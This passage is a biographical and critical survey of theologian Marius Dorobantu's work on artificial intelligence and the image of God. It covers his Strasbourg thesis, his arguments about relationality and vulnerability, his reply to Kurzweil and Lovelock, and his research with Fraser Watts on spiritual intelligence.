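# Marius Dorobantu, theologian of artificial intelligence and the image of God

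## Training and the Strasbourg doctorate, to 2020

Marius Dorobantu is a Romanian theologian who studies what artificial intelligence implies for the Christian belief that God made human beings in his own image. He is Assistant Professor of Theology and Artificial Intelligence at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam and a fellow of the International Society for Science and Religion (ISSR), according to his VU staff profile, *dr. Marius Dorobantu*. His field is theological anthropology, the study of what a human being is from a theological perspective. People who argue over whether a machine could be a person, or could deserve moral consideration, need some account of what makes a human being a person. In *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dorobantu observes that nobody has settled what the threshold for personhood is, and that the answer a society adopts will probably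 affect how it treats people, animals and robots. He gives intelligence little weight in his own answer, which therefore does not depend on machines remaining less capable than people.

### Background before the doctorate

The public record of his education before Strasbourg is thin. His VU profile lists no degree before his doctorate there, and neither do the short biographies from the Faraday Institute, a Cambridge centre for science and religion, and ISCAST (*Marius Dorobantu*), an Australian organisation that works on Christianity and science. RelBib (*Dorobantu, Marius*), a German library catalogue for religious studies, associates him with Romania and with doctoral study in theology at Strasbourg, but gives nothing earlier. He recalls that an event of 2016 caught the attention of "the theologian in me", which suggests he already thought of himself as a theologian by then, though he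 wrote the phrase six years later.

His religious affiliation should also be stated with care, though a good deal of evidence suggests Eastern Orthodoxy, the majority faith in Romania. He wrote a chapter on hesychasm, the Orthodox tradition of contemplative prayer, for a handbook on Mount Athos, the monastic peninsula in Greece. He draws on the Romanian Orthodox theologian Dumitru Stăniloae. The Australian Institute for Orthodox Christian Studies recorded a conversation with him, ISCAST's *Marius Dorobantu on AI and Christian Anthropology*. Nicolaidis and Costache's (2026) survey of Eastern Orthodox responses to AI lists his 2022 article first among recent scholarly publications.

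His topics and the people who invite and cite him make an Orthodox background likely, but none of this is a statement of his own faith. In a 2022 interview with the Romanian website IQads, titled *Marius Dorobantu*, he describes AI as the most exciting phenomenon around for someone with a deep curiosity about existential or spiritual questions, but he doesn't name a church. In his academic work he writes from within Christian doctrine, using "we" for the human beings whom God calls to a task.

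### Three readings of the image of God

In the first chapter of Genesis, God creates humans in his "image and likeness", but the text does not explain what the image consists of. Theologians, who often use the Latin term *imago Dei*, have interpreted it in different ways. The choice of interpretation matters because Christian thinkers have traditionally used the doctrine to explain what sets humans apart from other creatures, and now from machines.

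Dorobantu sorts the answers into three groups. Noreen Herzfeld had applied these to AI before him, in her 2002 book *In Our Image*, as *L'humain imago Dei et l'intelligence artificielle imago hominis ?* (2023) recounts.

- The substantive interpretation treats the image as a capacity that humans possess, usually reason. Dorobantu suspects the influence of the Aristotelian tradition, which regarded humans as rational animals.
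- The functional interpretation treats it as a task: to represent God by caring for and ruling creation. It leans on the study of other ancient Near Eastern cultures, where a king or pharaoh was the "image" of a god in the sense that he exercised authority on that god's behalf.
- The relational interpretation places the image in relationships with God and with other people. Its supporters point out that Genesis mentions the image and "male and female" in the same breath, and that the Christian God, as a Trinity, is himself a relationship.

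Most theologians once held the substantive view, but few do now, in large part because of evolutionary science. The view works best if there is some mental capacity that only humans have. Common descent makes such a sharp break hard to believe in, and researchers have found one supposedly unique capacity after another in other animals, at least in rudimentary form. A theologian who still wants to define the image by a capacity can accept that some animals share in it, or can keep moving to a capacity that has not yet been found in other animals.

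The other two interpretations don't need the gap, because God can give a task to, or begin a relationship with, a creature whose brain differs from an ape's only by degree. Dorobantu counts this as progress in theology and quotes the Victorian theologian Aubrey Moore, who said that Darwinism, "under the guise of a foe, did the work of a friend".

The functional reading rests on comparing Genesis with the texts of neighbouring cultures, and scholars could have arrived at it without Darwin. Dorobantu also grants that many animals reshape their environments (biologists call this niche construction) and that many live in relationships. He replies that human dominion is on a far greater scale and human relationships are more complex. But those are differences of degree, like the ones that undermined the substantive view, and a sufficiently capable machine could exceed the scale of human dominion.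 The newer readings really depend on a claim about God's choice, which biology can neither confirm nor refute.

### AlphaGo

In 2016 Google DeepMind's AI program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Dorobantu had learned Go as a child in 1996 and played ever since, both competitively and for pleasure. He told IQads that he cried when the score reached 3–0, and he calls the match a "turning point in my life".

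IBM's Deep Blue had not had this effect on the Go world when it beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. It won largely by brute force, calculating enough possible continuations to pick a winning one without needing to understand the game. Go has simple rules but more possible games than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could play it well that way. In the computer parlours of the 1990s, Dorobantu could easily beat the strongest Go programs available, though he was still close to a beginner. As he remembers it, people generally expected before 2016 that human-level play was decades away.

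Dorobantu also thought that losing at Go seemed to threaten more of what makes people human than losing at chess. Defeat at chess ended humans' lead in calculation, which few people considered central to being human. Go seemed to involve intuition, taste and character as well. Its masters calculate, but they often explain a move by saying that it felt right or looked beautiful, and the ancient Chinese counted the game among four essential arts, with music, calligraphy and painting. Dorobantu adds that patience, humility and courage tend to win, while greed and arrogance tend to lose.

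Dorobantu explains to IQads that DeepMind showed the program tens of thousands of games between strong human players and let it pick out the patterns, rather than teaching it what a good move is. That procedure doesn't look much like humility. Perhaps a program can acquire something like intuition and taste from examples. Or perhaps a player can win at Go without them, and the virtues of the human master are one of several routes to a good move. The match could not show which is true, though Dorobantu leans towards the second view in his later work.

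The match did not leave Dorobantu gloomy. Lee won the fourth game with a move commentators called the "hand of God", which AlphaGo had calculated to have a likelihood of one in ten thousand. Professionals have since studied the programs' games and revised principles that were thousands of years old, and Dorobantu finds this an encouraging model for other fields. Both of his accounts date from 2022, when he already had a career in the subject, so hindsight may have made the link between the match and his doctorate seem more direct than it was.

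### Two early publications

While still a doctoral candidate, Dorobantu wrote *Moral Orthoses* with Yorick Wilks, emeritus professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Sheffield. The article appeared in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science. Its central idea was Wilks's, and he had set it out alone earlier that year in a computing magazine article of the same title (Wilks 2019).

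An orthosis, such as a leg brace, supports a part of the body rather than replacing it as a prosthesis does. Dorobantu and Wilks's "moral orthosis" is a software agent that accompanies a person or machine and offers ethical explanations of their actions.

Dorobantu and Wilks begin their case for it by claiming that human beings are black boxes, as machine-learning systems are commonly accused of being. Following the philosopher John Gray, they argue that people seldom work through rules or consequences before they act, and that the reasons people give are often stories they tell themselves. If both humans and machines are opaque, their behaviour has to be explained from outside. Law courts already do this for human misbehaviour by looking for the best account of why someone did what they did. The software version would build on Wilks's earlier work on artificial "Companions", agents that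 get to know their owners through years of conversation.

Dorobantu and Wilks doubt that engineers could avoid the problem by building the right values in at the start. Even if someone found a way to make a machine's goals permanent, people disagree about which goals to choose. The two ask the reader to imagine that a nineteenth-century generation had made its own values permanent, including its acceptance of racial slavery.

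The part of the article closest to Dorobantu's thesis concerns what the computer scientist Neil Lawrence calls the embodiment factor, the ratio of how much a system can compute to how much it can communicate. On the article's figures, simulating a human brain would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second, while a person can communicate at most 60 bits per second, a ratio of roughly 10¹⁶. A desktop computer performs about 10¹⁰ operations and sends about 10⁹ bits per second, a ratio of 10. By this measure, a human being is about 10¹⁵ times more "locked in" than a desktop computer.

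Lawrence thinks this explains much about human minds. A brain that can send out so little information has to choose its messages well, so it simulates how other people will take them and what those people think of it. Self-consciousness may have started with this simulation. A computer can just send the data, so it has little need to model anyone. Dorobantu and Wilks compare this with the theologian Alistair McFadyen's 1990 argument that a person comes to be an "I" because others address him or her as "you". They conclude that a useful orthosis would need relationships and some form of embodiment, which might be a body or just a deliberate limit on its bandwidth.

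Lawrence's argument is suggestive, but it rests on two large differences between humans and computers, in bandwidth and in how many examples each needs to learn. The existence of both differences is weak evidence that one caused the other, and the article says only that they may be causally related. A more serious problem is that the orthosis supplies *possible* explanations, and nothing in the proposal ties them to the process that produced the behaviour. Such explanations may be good enough for a court, but they are much less useful to somebody who has to decide whether a machine is safe to run.

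At the end of the article, Dorobantu and Wilks write that consulting such a device is not idolatry as long as its users remember that it is a tool, like a diary. They also expect something in human beings to escape every artificial observer, and suggest that this may be because humans are made in the image of God.

The other early publication is "Will Robots Too Be in the Image of God?", a chapter on artificial consciousness in the collection *Theology and Westworld* (2020). *Westworld* is a television series about a theme park whose lifelike robots start to become conscious. AlphaGo had raised the question of what a machine can do, while the robots in the series raise the question of whether a machine with an inner life would share the status that Genesis gives to humans. Dorobantu calls such a machine strong AI, as opposed to weak AI, which only simulates a mind.

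### The thesis

Dorobantu defended his doctoral thesis at the University of Strasbourg on 9 September 2020. He wrote it in English and titled it *Theological anthropology and the possibility of human-level artificial intelligence*. The university classed it under ethics and religions.

Dorobantu did his doctorate in a Catholic research unit under Marie-Jo Thiel, an ethicist. Her work in those years ranged from prenatal testing to the Catholic Church's handling of sexual abuse, according to the Faculté de théologie catholique's *Rapport d'activités* for 2019–2020. Karsten Lehmkühler, who chaired the jury, belongs to the university's Protestant faculty, according to Cairn.info's *Karsten Lehmkühler*. The jury also included Lluis Oviedo; William Clocksin, who had written on AI and theological anthropology for the World Council of Churches; and Fraser Watts, who later became Dorobantu's closest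 collaborator.

The University of Strasbourg's Research Committee awarded the thesis a prize in 2021, according to VU Amsterdam's *University of Strasbourg PhD Thesis Prize 2020*. It seems to have been one of twenty prizes for theses defended in 2020, the number given in EM Strasbourg's *V. Lefebvre wins a University of Strasbourg dissertation award*. The university restricts public access to the full text until October 2029, so outside readers mostly know the argument from the abstract and later articles.

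Dorobantu asks whether theology could still speak of human distinctiveness and the image of God if AI reached human level, meaning that machines could do what humans can do, whether or not they worked or felt as humans do. He answers that it could, because intelligence in the sense of reasoning and problem solving was never the most distinctive thing about the image. He argues that AI research, the human sciences and theology each independently point to relationality as the key to being human.

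That claim depends heavily on the word "independently." Lawrence and McFadyen are a fair example, a computer scientist and a theologian who came to similar conclusions from very different starting points. Clocksin and Herzfeld are weaker examples because both write about AI and theology, so their agreement with theologians is less surprising.

From this Dorobantu builds an interpretation of the image of God with three levels. The base is a personal relationship that God begins with humanity. The second level is human nature, which is thoroughly relational. The third consists of the capacities that let people grow more like God as they use their freedom in relationships. He singles out the capacity to see others as persons as distinctively human.

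Capacities therefore still have a role, though a smaller one than in the substantive view, because they serve the relationship and do not constitute the image on their own. The choice of capacity still matters, since the question Darwin raised about reason also applies to seeing someone as a person. Could an animal or a machine do it? A machine might learn to if seeing someone as a person means treating them as one, reliably and in detail. But if it requires a conscious subject, a machine could do everything humans do and still lack this capacity.

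## The argument of 2021 and 2022 about what sets humans apart from AI

Dorobantu developed the ideas of his thesis in several articles over the next two years. In *Human-Level, but Non-Humanlike*, Dorobantu (2022) argues that a machine might reach human-level intelligence, and even have a mind, and still be very unlike a human being. (His publication list dates the article to 2021, the year of the journal volume, but it came out in March 2022.) He thinks a relational interpretation of the image of God best accommodates such a machine, provided the interpretation has several levels that require different amounts of theological belief. If these resemble the levels in the thesis, an atheist could accept that human nature is thoroughly relational, but only a believer could accept that God began the relationship underlying it.

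Dorobantu starts from the problem that theologians have too many good interpretations of the image of God, and he doubts that theology alone can decide between them. In *Cognitive Vulnerability, Artificial Intelligence, and the Image of God in Humans* (2021), he argues that comparing humans with animals doesn't narrow the choice much either. Humans differ from other animals in language, art, religion, long-term planning and much else, and any of these could be the difference that matters. A machine that could do all of these would rule most of them out. Whatever still separated people from that machine would be a better candidate.

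### Human-level but not humanlike

Dorobantu thinks people misjudge machines because they are used to animals, which seem more like humans the more intelligent they are. A machine can reach a human result by a very different route. His evidence in the 2021 article comes mostly from image recognition. A program learns to recognise cats from hundreds of thousands of pictures, while a person sometimes needs only one example. Such systems can perform very well, and he cites a Google program that reportedly detected breast cancer with 99% accuracy, against 81% for human pathologists. But they also fail in ways no human would. A few small stickers on a Stop sign can make the software in a self-driving car read it as a 45 mph speed limit.

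Many theologians would add that such machines have no inner life. The American theologian Ted Peters puts it as "nobody is at home". Dorobantu shares this intuition but doesn't base his argument on it, because nobody has a convincing theory of why humans are conscious. He also finds the usual objection that machines only follow algorithms inconclusive, since a scientist could describe humans as following biological ones. He therefore allows that a conscious machine might exist one day, but expects that its different body, senses and needs would give it an inner life very unlike a human one. This makes his argument stronger than one that depends on machines never becoming conscious.

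He responds similarly to the philosopher John Searle, who held that only biological brains could have minds but never explained which materials would work. Dorobantu suggests considering history as well as material. Anything with a *humanlike* mind would need both a biological brain and something like human evolution, with its culture and its particular dangers, though other kinds of mind could still be possible.

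### Vulnerability

*Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* explains why this difference should matter for relationships. Dorobantu traces human relationships to need in the paper, which won a prize from the Australian Theology Research Foundation, according to VU Amsterdam. People are mortal and depend on one another. They also don't fully understand their own motives, so they try to know themselves through other people. He thinks the same sense of incompleteness leads them to look for God, and he compares it with Augustine's restless heart.

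Deep relationships are risky because the other person can hurt you. A machine with copies of itself on several computers would be virtually immortal and risk very little, so Dorobantu asks how it could enter into such a relationship. He also expects advanced AI to be hyper-rational, choosing every action by calculating the best outcome. Such a being would be unlikely to fall in love, which is "certainly not a rational thing to do".

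In the 2021 article, Dorobantu extends the idea of vulnerability from the body to the mind. He draws on William Clocksin, a computer scientist who later sat on his thesis jury. Clocksin had pointed out in 2003 that people happily hold contradictory views and often reason towards conclusions they already wanted, and that this works well enough in everyday life. Dorobantu further suggests that some of these faults make relationships possible.

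One of his examples is the belief that other people have minds. Nobody can prove it, but people assume it and treat each other as persons, which a perfectly rational machine might not do. This example is weaker than it looks, because a belief can be reasonable without proof. Other people have similar brains and behave in similar ways, so a rational machine could well conclude that they have minds.

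His other example is what psychologists call hyperactive agency detection, the tendency to see somebody's intention behind thunder or a noise in the forest. On one hypothesis, early humans got their first religious ideas this way. Dorobantu observes that if God exists, people may have found him through a systematic error, like someone who solves an equation by making mistakes that cancel out.

This suggests to him that human intelligence may sit in a "Goldilocks zone", neither too low nor too high for personal relationships. He finds support in the incarnation, the Christian belief that God became human in Jesus. The New Testament presents Christ as the fullest image of God, so Dorobantu asks what human beings needed to be like for God to become one. They needed to be able to love freely, recognise others as persons and be open to revelation, but they did not need perfect logic or complete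 control of their surroundings. In Jesus, God also accepted suffering and death. Dorobantu concludes that people resemble God when they are loving and vulnerable, "not when we are mighty and unbreakable".

### AI as a test of theology

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Testing Ground for Key Theological Questions*, also from 2022, Dorobantu turns this way of working into a general method. AI researchers start from different assumptions about what a mind is, so how well their machines work is some evidence for or against those assumptions. Early researchers mostly treated intelligence as the manipulation of symbols, which needs no body. When that approach struggled, some roboticists built machines that learned by moving around in the world. Dorobantu counts this in favour of the biblical picture of a person as embodied and social, and against a sharp division between mind and body.

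It's a good test, but the result looks different now. Large language models, which have no bodies and learn mostly from text, have become the most capable general AI systems. If the failures of disembodied AI supported his view of the person, these successes should count against it. He could reply that the models learn from the writing of people who had bodies. That may be right, but it makes the test much harder to interpret.

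The article also compares his position with those of other theologians who know AI well. Noreen Herzfeld thinks that people build AI because they want an "other" to relate to, and that they will fail because a machine cannot have authentic relationships. Anne Foerst, who worked with the team behind the humanoid robot Cog at MIT, is willing to drop the claim that the image of God separates humans from machines. She sees the image as a task that a sufficiently intelligent robot could also choose to take on. Dorobantu agrees with Herzfeld that relationships are central but is less certain about what machines can never do. He argues against Foerst that even a conscious robot might be so strange that it would be unclear whether to call it a person.

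### Could AI be a better ruler of creation?

So far the argument favours the relational interpretation. The functional interpretation, on which humans represent God by caring for the world, seems weaker because a machine might do the caring better, a possibility Dorobantu takes seriously. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a superintelligence that could act as an oracle answering questions, a genie carrying out commands, or a sovereign governing the world. Dorobantu thinks people might hand over power willingly, since they already let algorithms decide what they read and how much they can borrow. Humans have also cared for the world poorly, and he mentions factory farming and the warming of the atmosphere as examples.

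He replies with Dumitru Stăniloae's idea that human beings have a priestly vocation. Their job is to raise the material world to a "supreme spiritualisation", so that it becomes transparent and people can meet God through it. God and humans both do this work freely, and they do it together. An AI might manage every forest and fishery better than people do without contributing anything to that encounter.

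The reply saves the functional interpretation but concedes a lot. Nobody can observe how far the world has become spiritual, so nothing a machine achieved could count against the claim. The reply also allows that AI may outdo humans at ordinary stewardship, which the dominion over fish, birds and cattle in Genesis seems very much to include. Somebody could therefore accept everything Stăniloae says about priesthood and still want to let a machine run the planet.

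### Humanity as midwife

Dorobantu also uses Stăniloae's idea to argue against a rival account of what humans are for. The futurists Ray Kurzweil and James Lovelock both see humanity as the species that gives birth to something greater, a view that Dorobantu (2021) calls the "midwife proposal" in *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us*.

Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that AI would reach human level by 2029 and that humans would merge with machines around 2045. The resulting hybrids would spread from Earth and reorganise matter across the universe so that it could compute. Lovelock expected electronic life to succeed humans rather than merge with them. It would think about 10,000 times faster than people, and would probably keep them around because biological life helps to cool the planet. Later it would convert the matter of the universe into information.

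This sounds a little like Christian theology. Stăniloae and the Catholic theologian Karl Rahner both wrote that matter tends to develop towards spirit, with humans playing a central part. But in the prize-winning article of 2022, Dorobantu argues for two reasons that "information" is not just the modern word for spirit.

Spirit and information have little in common beyond being immaterial. Spirit, in the Christian sense, belongs to a reality that transcends the world, while information is one way of describing the world. For Stăniloae, the world becomes spiritual so that God and human beings can meet in love, whereas Kurzweil and Lovelock treat a universe full of intelligence as the goal. Dorobantu asks what would happen after the universe reached that goal, and suspects it would resemble what physicists call heat death, in which nothing more can happen.

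The first reason mostly restates what Christians mean by spirit, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that spirit exists. The second is more interesting, though the comparison with heat death is poor, because a computing universe would be using energy, and in heat death no usable energy remains. Kurzweil could also answer that intelligent beings would find purposes of their own. Dorobantu finds it hard to imagine what these could be without an infinite God, but admits that this may be a failure of our imagination.

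Dorobantu also makes the point about purpose in his 2021 article on the midwife proposal, where he names two more differences. Christians believe that humans could never make the world spiritual without God's help. They also believe that God made humans in his image and became human himself, which suggests to Dorobantu that humans, despite their limits, don't need more advanced beings to replace them.

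One of Dorobantu's scientific objections is that if the universe favours intelligence, astronomers should have found signs of older civilisations, and so far they have found none. Kurzweil and Lovelock both answer that humans happen to be first. Dorobantu prefers the suggestion of Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord that intelligent life may be extraordinarily rare, which would make it hard to see how the universe could be striving to produce it. He is less convincing when he argues that matter cannot turn into information because the two belong to different levels of description. This objection applies to Lovelock's wording, but Kurzweil's argument only requires matter to compute, as it already does in any laptop.

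The best objection in *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us*, which requires no theology, is that a superintelligence might outperform humans at everything and experience nothing. Dorobantu points out that a universe full of mindless machines would not have "awakened" in any sense worth caring about, so the midwife proposal only makes sense if the successors are conscious, an assumption its supporters rarely state. This is more of a problem for Lovelock than for Kurzweil, because Kurzweil's successors begin as conscious people. Dorobantu also fears that anyone who made cosmic intelligence the highest good would come to value human lives by how much they contributed to it, though he says neither man intends this.

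### Does the boundary keep moving?

Research on animals repeatedly forced defenders of the substantive interpretation to retreat, and Dorobantu seems open to the same problem from AI. If he looks for human distinctiveness wherever AI struggles, each new system may force him to look somewhere else.

Dorobantu replies that human distinctiveness is part of what God has revealed, so it is "non-negotiable in its core claim". If a machine copied all human behaviour, theologians would have to work out a new explanation of the doctrine, but they would not have to give it up. The following year he added that they should base distinctiveness on God's relationship with people and on people's relationships with each other, rather than on "what humans are on the inside". He worries partly that people tend to stop admiring a machine once they understand how it works, and he would not want human beings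 to lose their dignity if science ever explained them completely.

This protects the doctrine, but it also means that AI can never be evidence for or against human distinctiveness itself. AI can only help theologians choose between explanations of that distinctiveness. Dorobantu mostly uses it this way, so he may not object to the limit.

The role of vulnerability in the argument is harder to explain. Need, mortality and incomplete self-knowledge are human characteristics. If the image of God consists in these, Dorobantu has a new substantive interpretation that replaces reason with weaknesses. If the image consists in God's relationship with humanity, then vulnerability only describes how people live out that relationship. A machine's lack of vulnerability would not then exclude it from bearing the image, because God could presumably begin a relationship with a machine too.

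Vulnerability also fails to separate humans from animals, since a wolf is mortal and depends on its pack. The Goldilocks zone is meant to exclude animals at one end and machines at the other, but Dorobantu gives no independent way of telling where the zone begins and ends.

### Must AI be rational and invulnerable?

The journal accepted the prize-winning article on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Judging by language models like the one behind ChatGPT, the hyper-rational machine looks like a poor guess about AI. These models learn by predicting human writing, which is full of wishful thinking and bad arguments, and this training doesn't require them to calculate the best outcome before they act.

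Dorobantu already had reasons to doubt that AI would be hyper-rational, since software can mistake a Stop sign for a speed limit. He also assumes that an AI would understand its own internal states. But he explains in the 2021 article that the programmers of a neural network may not know how it reaches its conclusions, and it's not obvious why the network would understand this any better than they do.

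His stronger reply would be that origins matter. Human biases come from a long history of needing food, safety and each other, while a model picks up the same biases from text without having those needs. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?* (2022), Sara Lumbreras gives the example of a cockatoo that learns to say "I miss you" by imitation, which nobody takes as a report of what the bird feels. She therefore proposes judging behaviour by how it came about. By that test, a language model could be irrational in very human-sounding ways and still be non-humanlike, so Dorobantu's main thesis can survive without the claim about hyper-rationality. He has stood by the thesis since chatbots became common. In *A for Artificial, but Also Alien* (2024), he argues that even the virtues of a conscious AI would be alien to human ones.

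It is also doubtful that AI would be invulnerable. A backup only saves a machine from death if the restored copy is the same individual, and philosophers disagree about whether even a copied person would be the same person. The owner of a system can delete every copy, and engineers could build one that cannot be copied. Dorobantu discusses the mathematician John Puddefoot, who argued in 1996 that a robot with humanlike intelligence would have to feel pain and know that it would die. If Puddefoot is right, designers could choose to make a machine vulnerable.

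One can also argue that invulnerability would improve relationships. Lumbreras reports the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More's view that machines without human frailty could love without jealousy and give without fear. Lumbreras doubts that current technology can produce an inner life, but she thinks that if later technology did, machines might have a deeper relationship with God than humans do.

Dorobantu would say that love without risk stays shallow, but his own theology makes this harder to maintain. Christians have traditionally held that God needs nothing, and Dorobantu says that God *chose* to become vulnerable out of love. So a being that starts out invulnerable can love by accepting a risk it could have avoided. A conscious machine that gave up its backups for someone's sake would be closer to God's example, in one respect, than humans are, because no human chose to be mortal.

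### People who cannot form relationships

Some people, such as those with very advanced dementia, may be unable to take part in relationships in the way Dorobantu describes. Lumbreras notes that disability theologians have criticised the functional interpretation because it seems to leave out anyone who cannot perform the function. The relational interpretation could leave people out in the same way. In an article in the *Journal of Disability & Religion*, Dorobantu writes that being in God's image implies being "capable of relationship" with God and with others. He discusses vulnerability there as a trait of the whole species and doesn't consider people who lack the capacity for relationship.

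Dorobantu could answer this from his own work. In the same article he says that humanity's existence depends at the deepest level on its continual relationship with God, and in the thesis he says that God begins that relationship. A person who can no longer recognise anyone would therefore still be in that relationship. Dorobantu comes close to saying this when he refuses to base dignity on what humans are on the inside.

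In *The Imago Dei*, Xu (2026) starts instead from the whole person, body and mind, and extends the religious and ethical meaning of the image of God to everyone, including atheists. This might include people with profound disabilities more directly. But Xu also links the image to stories of how people act ethically towards others, so this account too raises a question about people who cannot act.

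Dorobantu's answer is probably good enough for believers, provided that God's relationship with a person does not depend on that person's response. Atheists can accept only the levels of his account that concern human nature and human capacities, and some people fall short at those levels.

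## Amsterdam and the work with Fraser Watts, from 2020

Dorobantu began teaching at VU Amsterdam in the 2020–21 academic year, around the time he finished his doctorate. He was still a postdoctoral research associate and lecturer in December 2022, when he published *Artificial Intelligence as a Testing Ground for Key Theological Questions*, and he gave the same job title in a paper a year later. He became an assistant professor later, probably in 2024 or early 2025.

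Most of the courses VU Amsterdam lists for him are general, such as ethics and theories of religion. He supervised Michiel Bouman's master's thesis on spiritual intelligence in the medieval mystic Meister Eckhart and the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist. The thesis won the Jan Brouwer Thesis Prize, a national award, in 2024. He also reviews manuscripts for two academic publishers and nine journals.

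### Fraser Watts and the first project

Dorobantu has done much of his research since 2020 with Fraser Watts, who had sat on his thesis jury. Watts is a former president of the British Psychological Society and taught theology and science at Cambridge. He is now Executive Secretary of the ISSR, a learned society that dates from 2002, according to his *January 2025 Blog* (Watts, 2025). Dorobantu was elected to its executive board in 2022.

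Their first project together, "Understanding Spiritual Intelligence", began three weeks after Dorobantu's thesis defence and ran until July 2023. The Templeton World Charity Foundation gave the ISSR $949,197 for it. The foundation's *Understanding Spiritual Intelligence* names Yorick Wilks, Dorobantu's co-author on moral orthoses, as the director.

When Watts announced the project in 2020, he said that religious people mostly worried about AI and that the team wanted to use it. Computer models had forced psychologists to be more precise, and he hoped they could do the same for people who study religion. The team asked how people use their minds in spiritual life, and whether they use them differently elsewhere. It included William Clocksin and Rowan Williams, the theologian and former Archbishop of Canterbury, along with more than a dozen others from psychology, linguistics, biology and philosophy.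 Dorobantu worked on a theological understanding of intelligence that drew on AI and evolutionary science.

Among the other members, Clocksin wrote a program in which simulated agents with different needs and values form something like friendships, and Wilks worked on an artificial companion for conversations about spiritual matters. Watts reports in *Understanding Spiritual Intelligence* that in the first trials a hidden person wrote the computer's replies, and participants found the conversations acceptable and helpful. The trials show that people will discuss spiritual questions with something they take to be a computer, but not that a computer would be any good at it. The team then tried GPT-3, an early large language model, and had it draw on one of Watts's books.

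### Is there a spiritual intelligence?

The psychologist Robert Emmons proposed in 1999 that spirituality is a kind of intelligence. Many readers took this as an addition to Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, which treats verbal, mathematical and other abilities as distinct. Gardner had eight criteria for a new intelligence and didn't think spirituality qualified.

In *Is There 'Spiritual Intelligence'?*, Watts and Dorobantu (2023) suggest that people had been arguing about two different claims. The strong claim is that a separate spiritual intelligence exists and meets Gardner's criteria. The weak claim is that people use their ordinary intelligence in a distinctive way when they pray, meditate or lead a spiritual life. Watts and Dorobantu reject the strong claim and defend the weak one. They developed the ideas together, though Watts wrote the first draft.

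They argue against the strong claim by testing it against Gardner's criteria. One criterion is that brain damage can affect one intelligence and spare the others. The most promising region for spiritual experience is the periaqueductal gray, in the brainstem, but it also plays a part in fear, pain and altruism. Gardner also looks for a core set of mental operations. Religion has plenty of symbols but no obvious equivalent of the operations that arithmetic performs on numbers. He looks for prodigies too. Many people would agree that Mother Teresa was spiritually gifted, but such judgements depend on culture and politics much more than judgements of how well somebody plays the piano.

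The best evidence for a separate intelligence comes from questionnaires, which measure *something* consistently. But Watts and Dorobantu argue that nobody has shown that the scores are largely independent of other intelligences, or that they predict how well a person does anything.

They admit that Gardner's original intelligences may not all meet his criteria either, so failing a few of them is not very damaging. The objection to the questionnaires is stronger because it doesn't depend on Gardner. Anyone who says that two abilities are separate should be able to show that people can be good at one and bad at the other. Amram (2022), in *The Intelligence of Spiritual Intelligence*, had argued for the idea of spiritual intelligence in the same special issue a few months earlier.

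### Knowing things differently

The weak claim needs some account of what makes spiritual understanding distinctive, and Watts and Dorobantu offer six features. Spiritual understanding is hard to put into words, and it involves the body. It involves open attention, like that of a birdwatcher who doesn't know what will turn up. It also involves looking for the same pattern in different places, as Christians find death and new life in baptism as well as in the resurrection. It means taking part in what is known rather than observing it from a distance, and it grows out of relationships with other people.

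In *Spiritual Intelligence*, Watts sums up another joint paper, from 2023, by saying that spiritual intelligence is less about processing different kinds of information than about processing information differently. He doesn't rule out that exceptional experiences can reveal something about reality, but the theory doesn't depend on them or on any secret source of information, so an atheist could accept nearly all of it.

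The obvious objection is that spiritual intelligence isn't an intelligence. If people use the same mental abilities in prayer as in everything else, the phrase seems too grand a term for a habit of attention. Watts and Dorobantu answer that most such objections target the strong claim, which they have already given up. They also use "intelligence" broadly, to include intuition and bodily understanding as well as reasoning.

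The answer works, but it leaves the weak claim very weak. Dorobantu and Watts say it is in one sense obvious that people behave intelligently in spiritual life. The six marks are meant to add to this, but Watts grants that spiritual thinking has much in common with aesthetic, moral and interpersonal intelligence. Someone absorbed in a poem or a close friendship could show most of the marks. Calling something an intelligence also suggests that people can be better or worse at it, and the paper has no test for this. "Spiritual ways of thinking" would describe what Dorobantu and Watts defend just as well.

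### A mind with two centres

Watts and Dorobantu explain the marks using Interacting Cognitive Subsystems (ICS), a model of the mind by the psychologist Philip Barnard, a member of the project team. ICS divides the mind into nine subsystems, each handling one kind of information. Most deal with the senses, speech or movement, but two are central. The *implicational* subsystem is intuitive, takes in patterns as wholes, and resembles the central intelligence of other primates. The *propositional* subsystem works with concepts and statements, and only humans have it.

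Information about the state of the body goes directly to the implicational, or intuitive, subsystem but not to the propositional, or conceptual, one. Only the propositional subsystem has a direct route to words. Someone who meditates on her breathing is sending information to the implicational subsystem and giving the propositional one less to do. If she comes to understand something, she has to translate it into concepts before she can say it. This may be why mystics often write at length about an experience and still feel that they have missed the point.

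The explanation is neat, but it creates a problem for theology. Theologians usually say that spiritual experience is hard to describe because God exceeds human language, and Watts and Dorobantu accept both explanations. But the same model should also make ordinary experiences, such as the taste of coffee, hard to describe. If the structure of the mind is enough to make an experience hard to describe, the difficulty is no evidence that the person met anything transcendent.

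The evidence for the model is also indirect. Watts and Dorobantu point out that several other theorists divide thinking into an intuitive and a conceptual mode, among them McGilchrist, who links the modes to the right and left halves of the brain. This gives some support to the idea of two modes, but not to Barnard's nine subsystems or the particular connections between them, which most of the model's explanations depend on.

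ICS also fits awkwardly with Dorobantu's interest in human distinctiveness. If the model is right, people at prayer rely mainly on a kind of thinking they share with apes and hold back the kind that only humans have. He and Watts accept this and see a lesson in it. Christians have often distrusted the body and trusted the intellect, but on this model the conceptual mind is the one more likely to make people selfish when it takes over.

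Humans would then have to be distinctive in having both modes. Animals lack the conceptual one, and Watts said in 2020 that AI researchers had so far concentrated on the analytical one. The contrast with AI is doubtful. It fits early, symbol-based AI well, but the pattern-learning of AlphaGo and later language models looks more like the intuitive subsystem without a body. The body may be the difference that matters, but then the contrast between two kinds of thinking would explain little about how humans differ from AI.

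### Persons and relationships

In *The Relational Turn in Understanding Personhood* (2023), Watts and Dorobantu move from intelligence to persons. They endorse the radical view that relationships *constitute* human beings, which means that nobody is a complete person before relating to others. They say this view fits even hermits, because hermits have visitors and supporters and see themselves as following earlier hermits.

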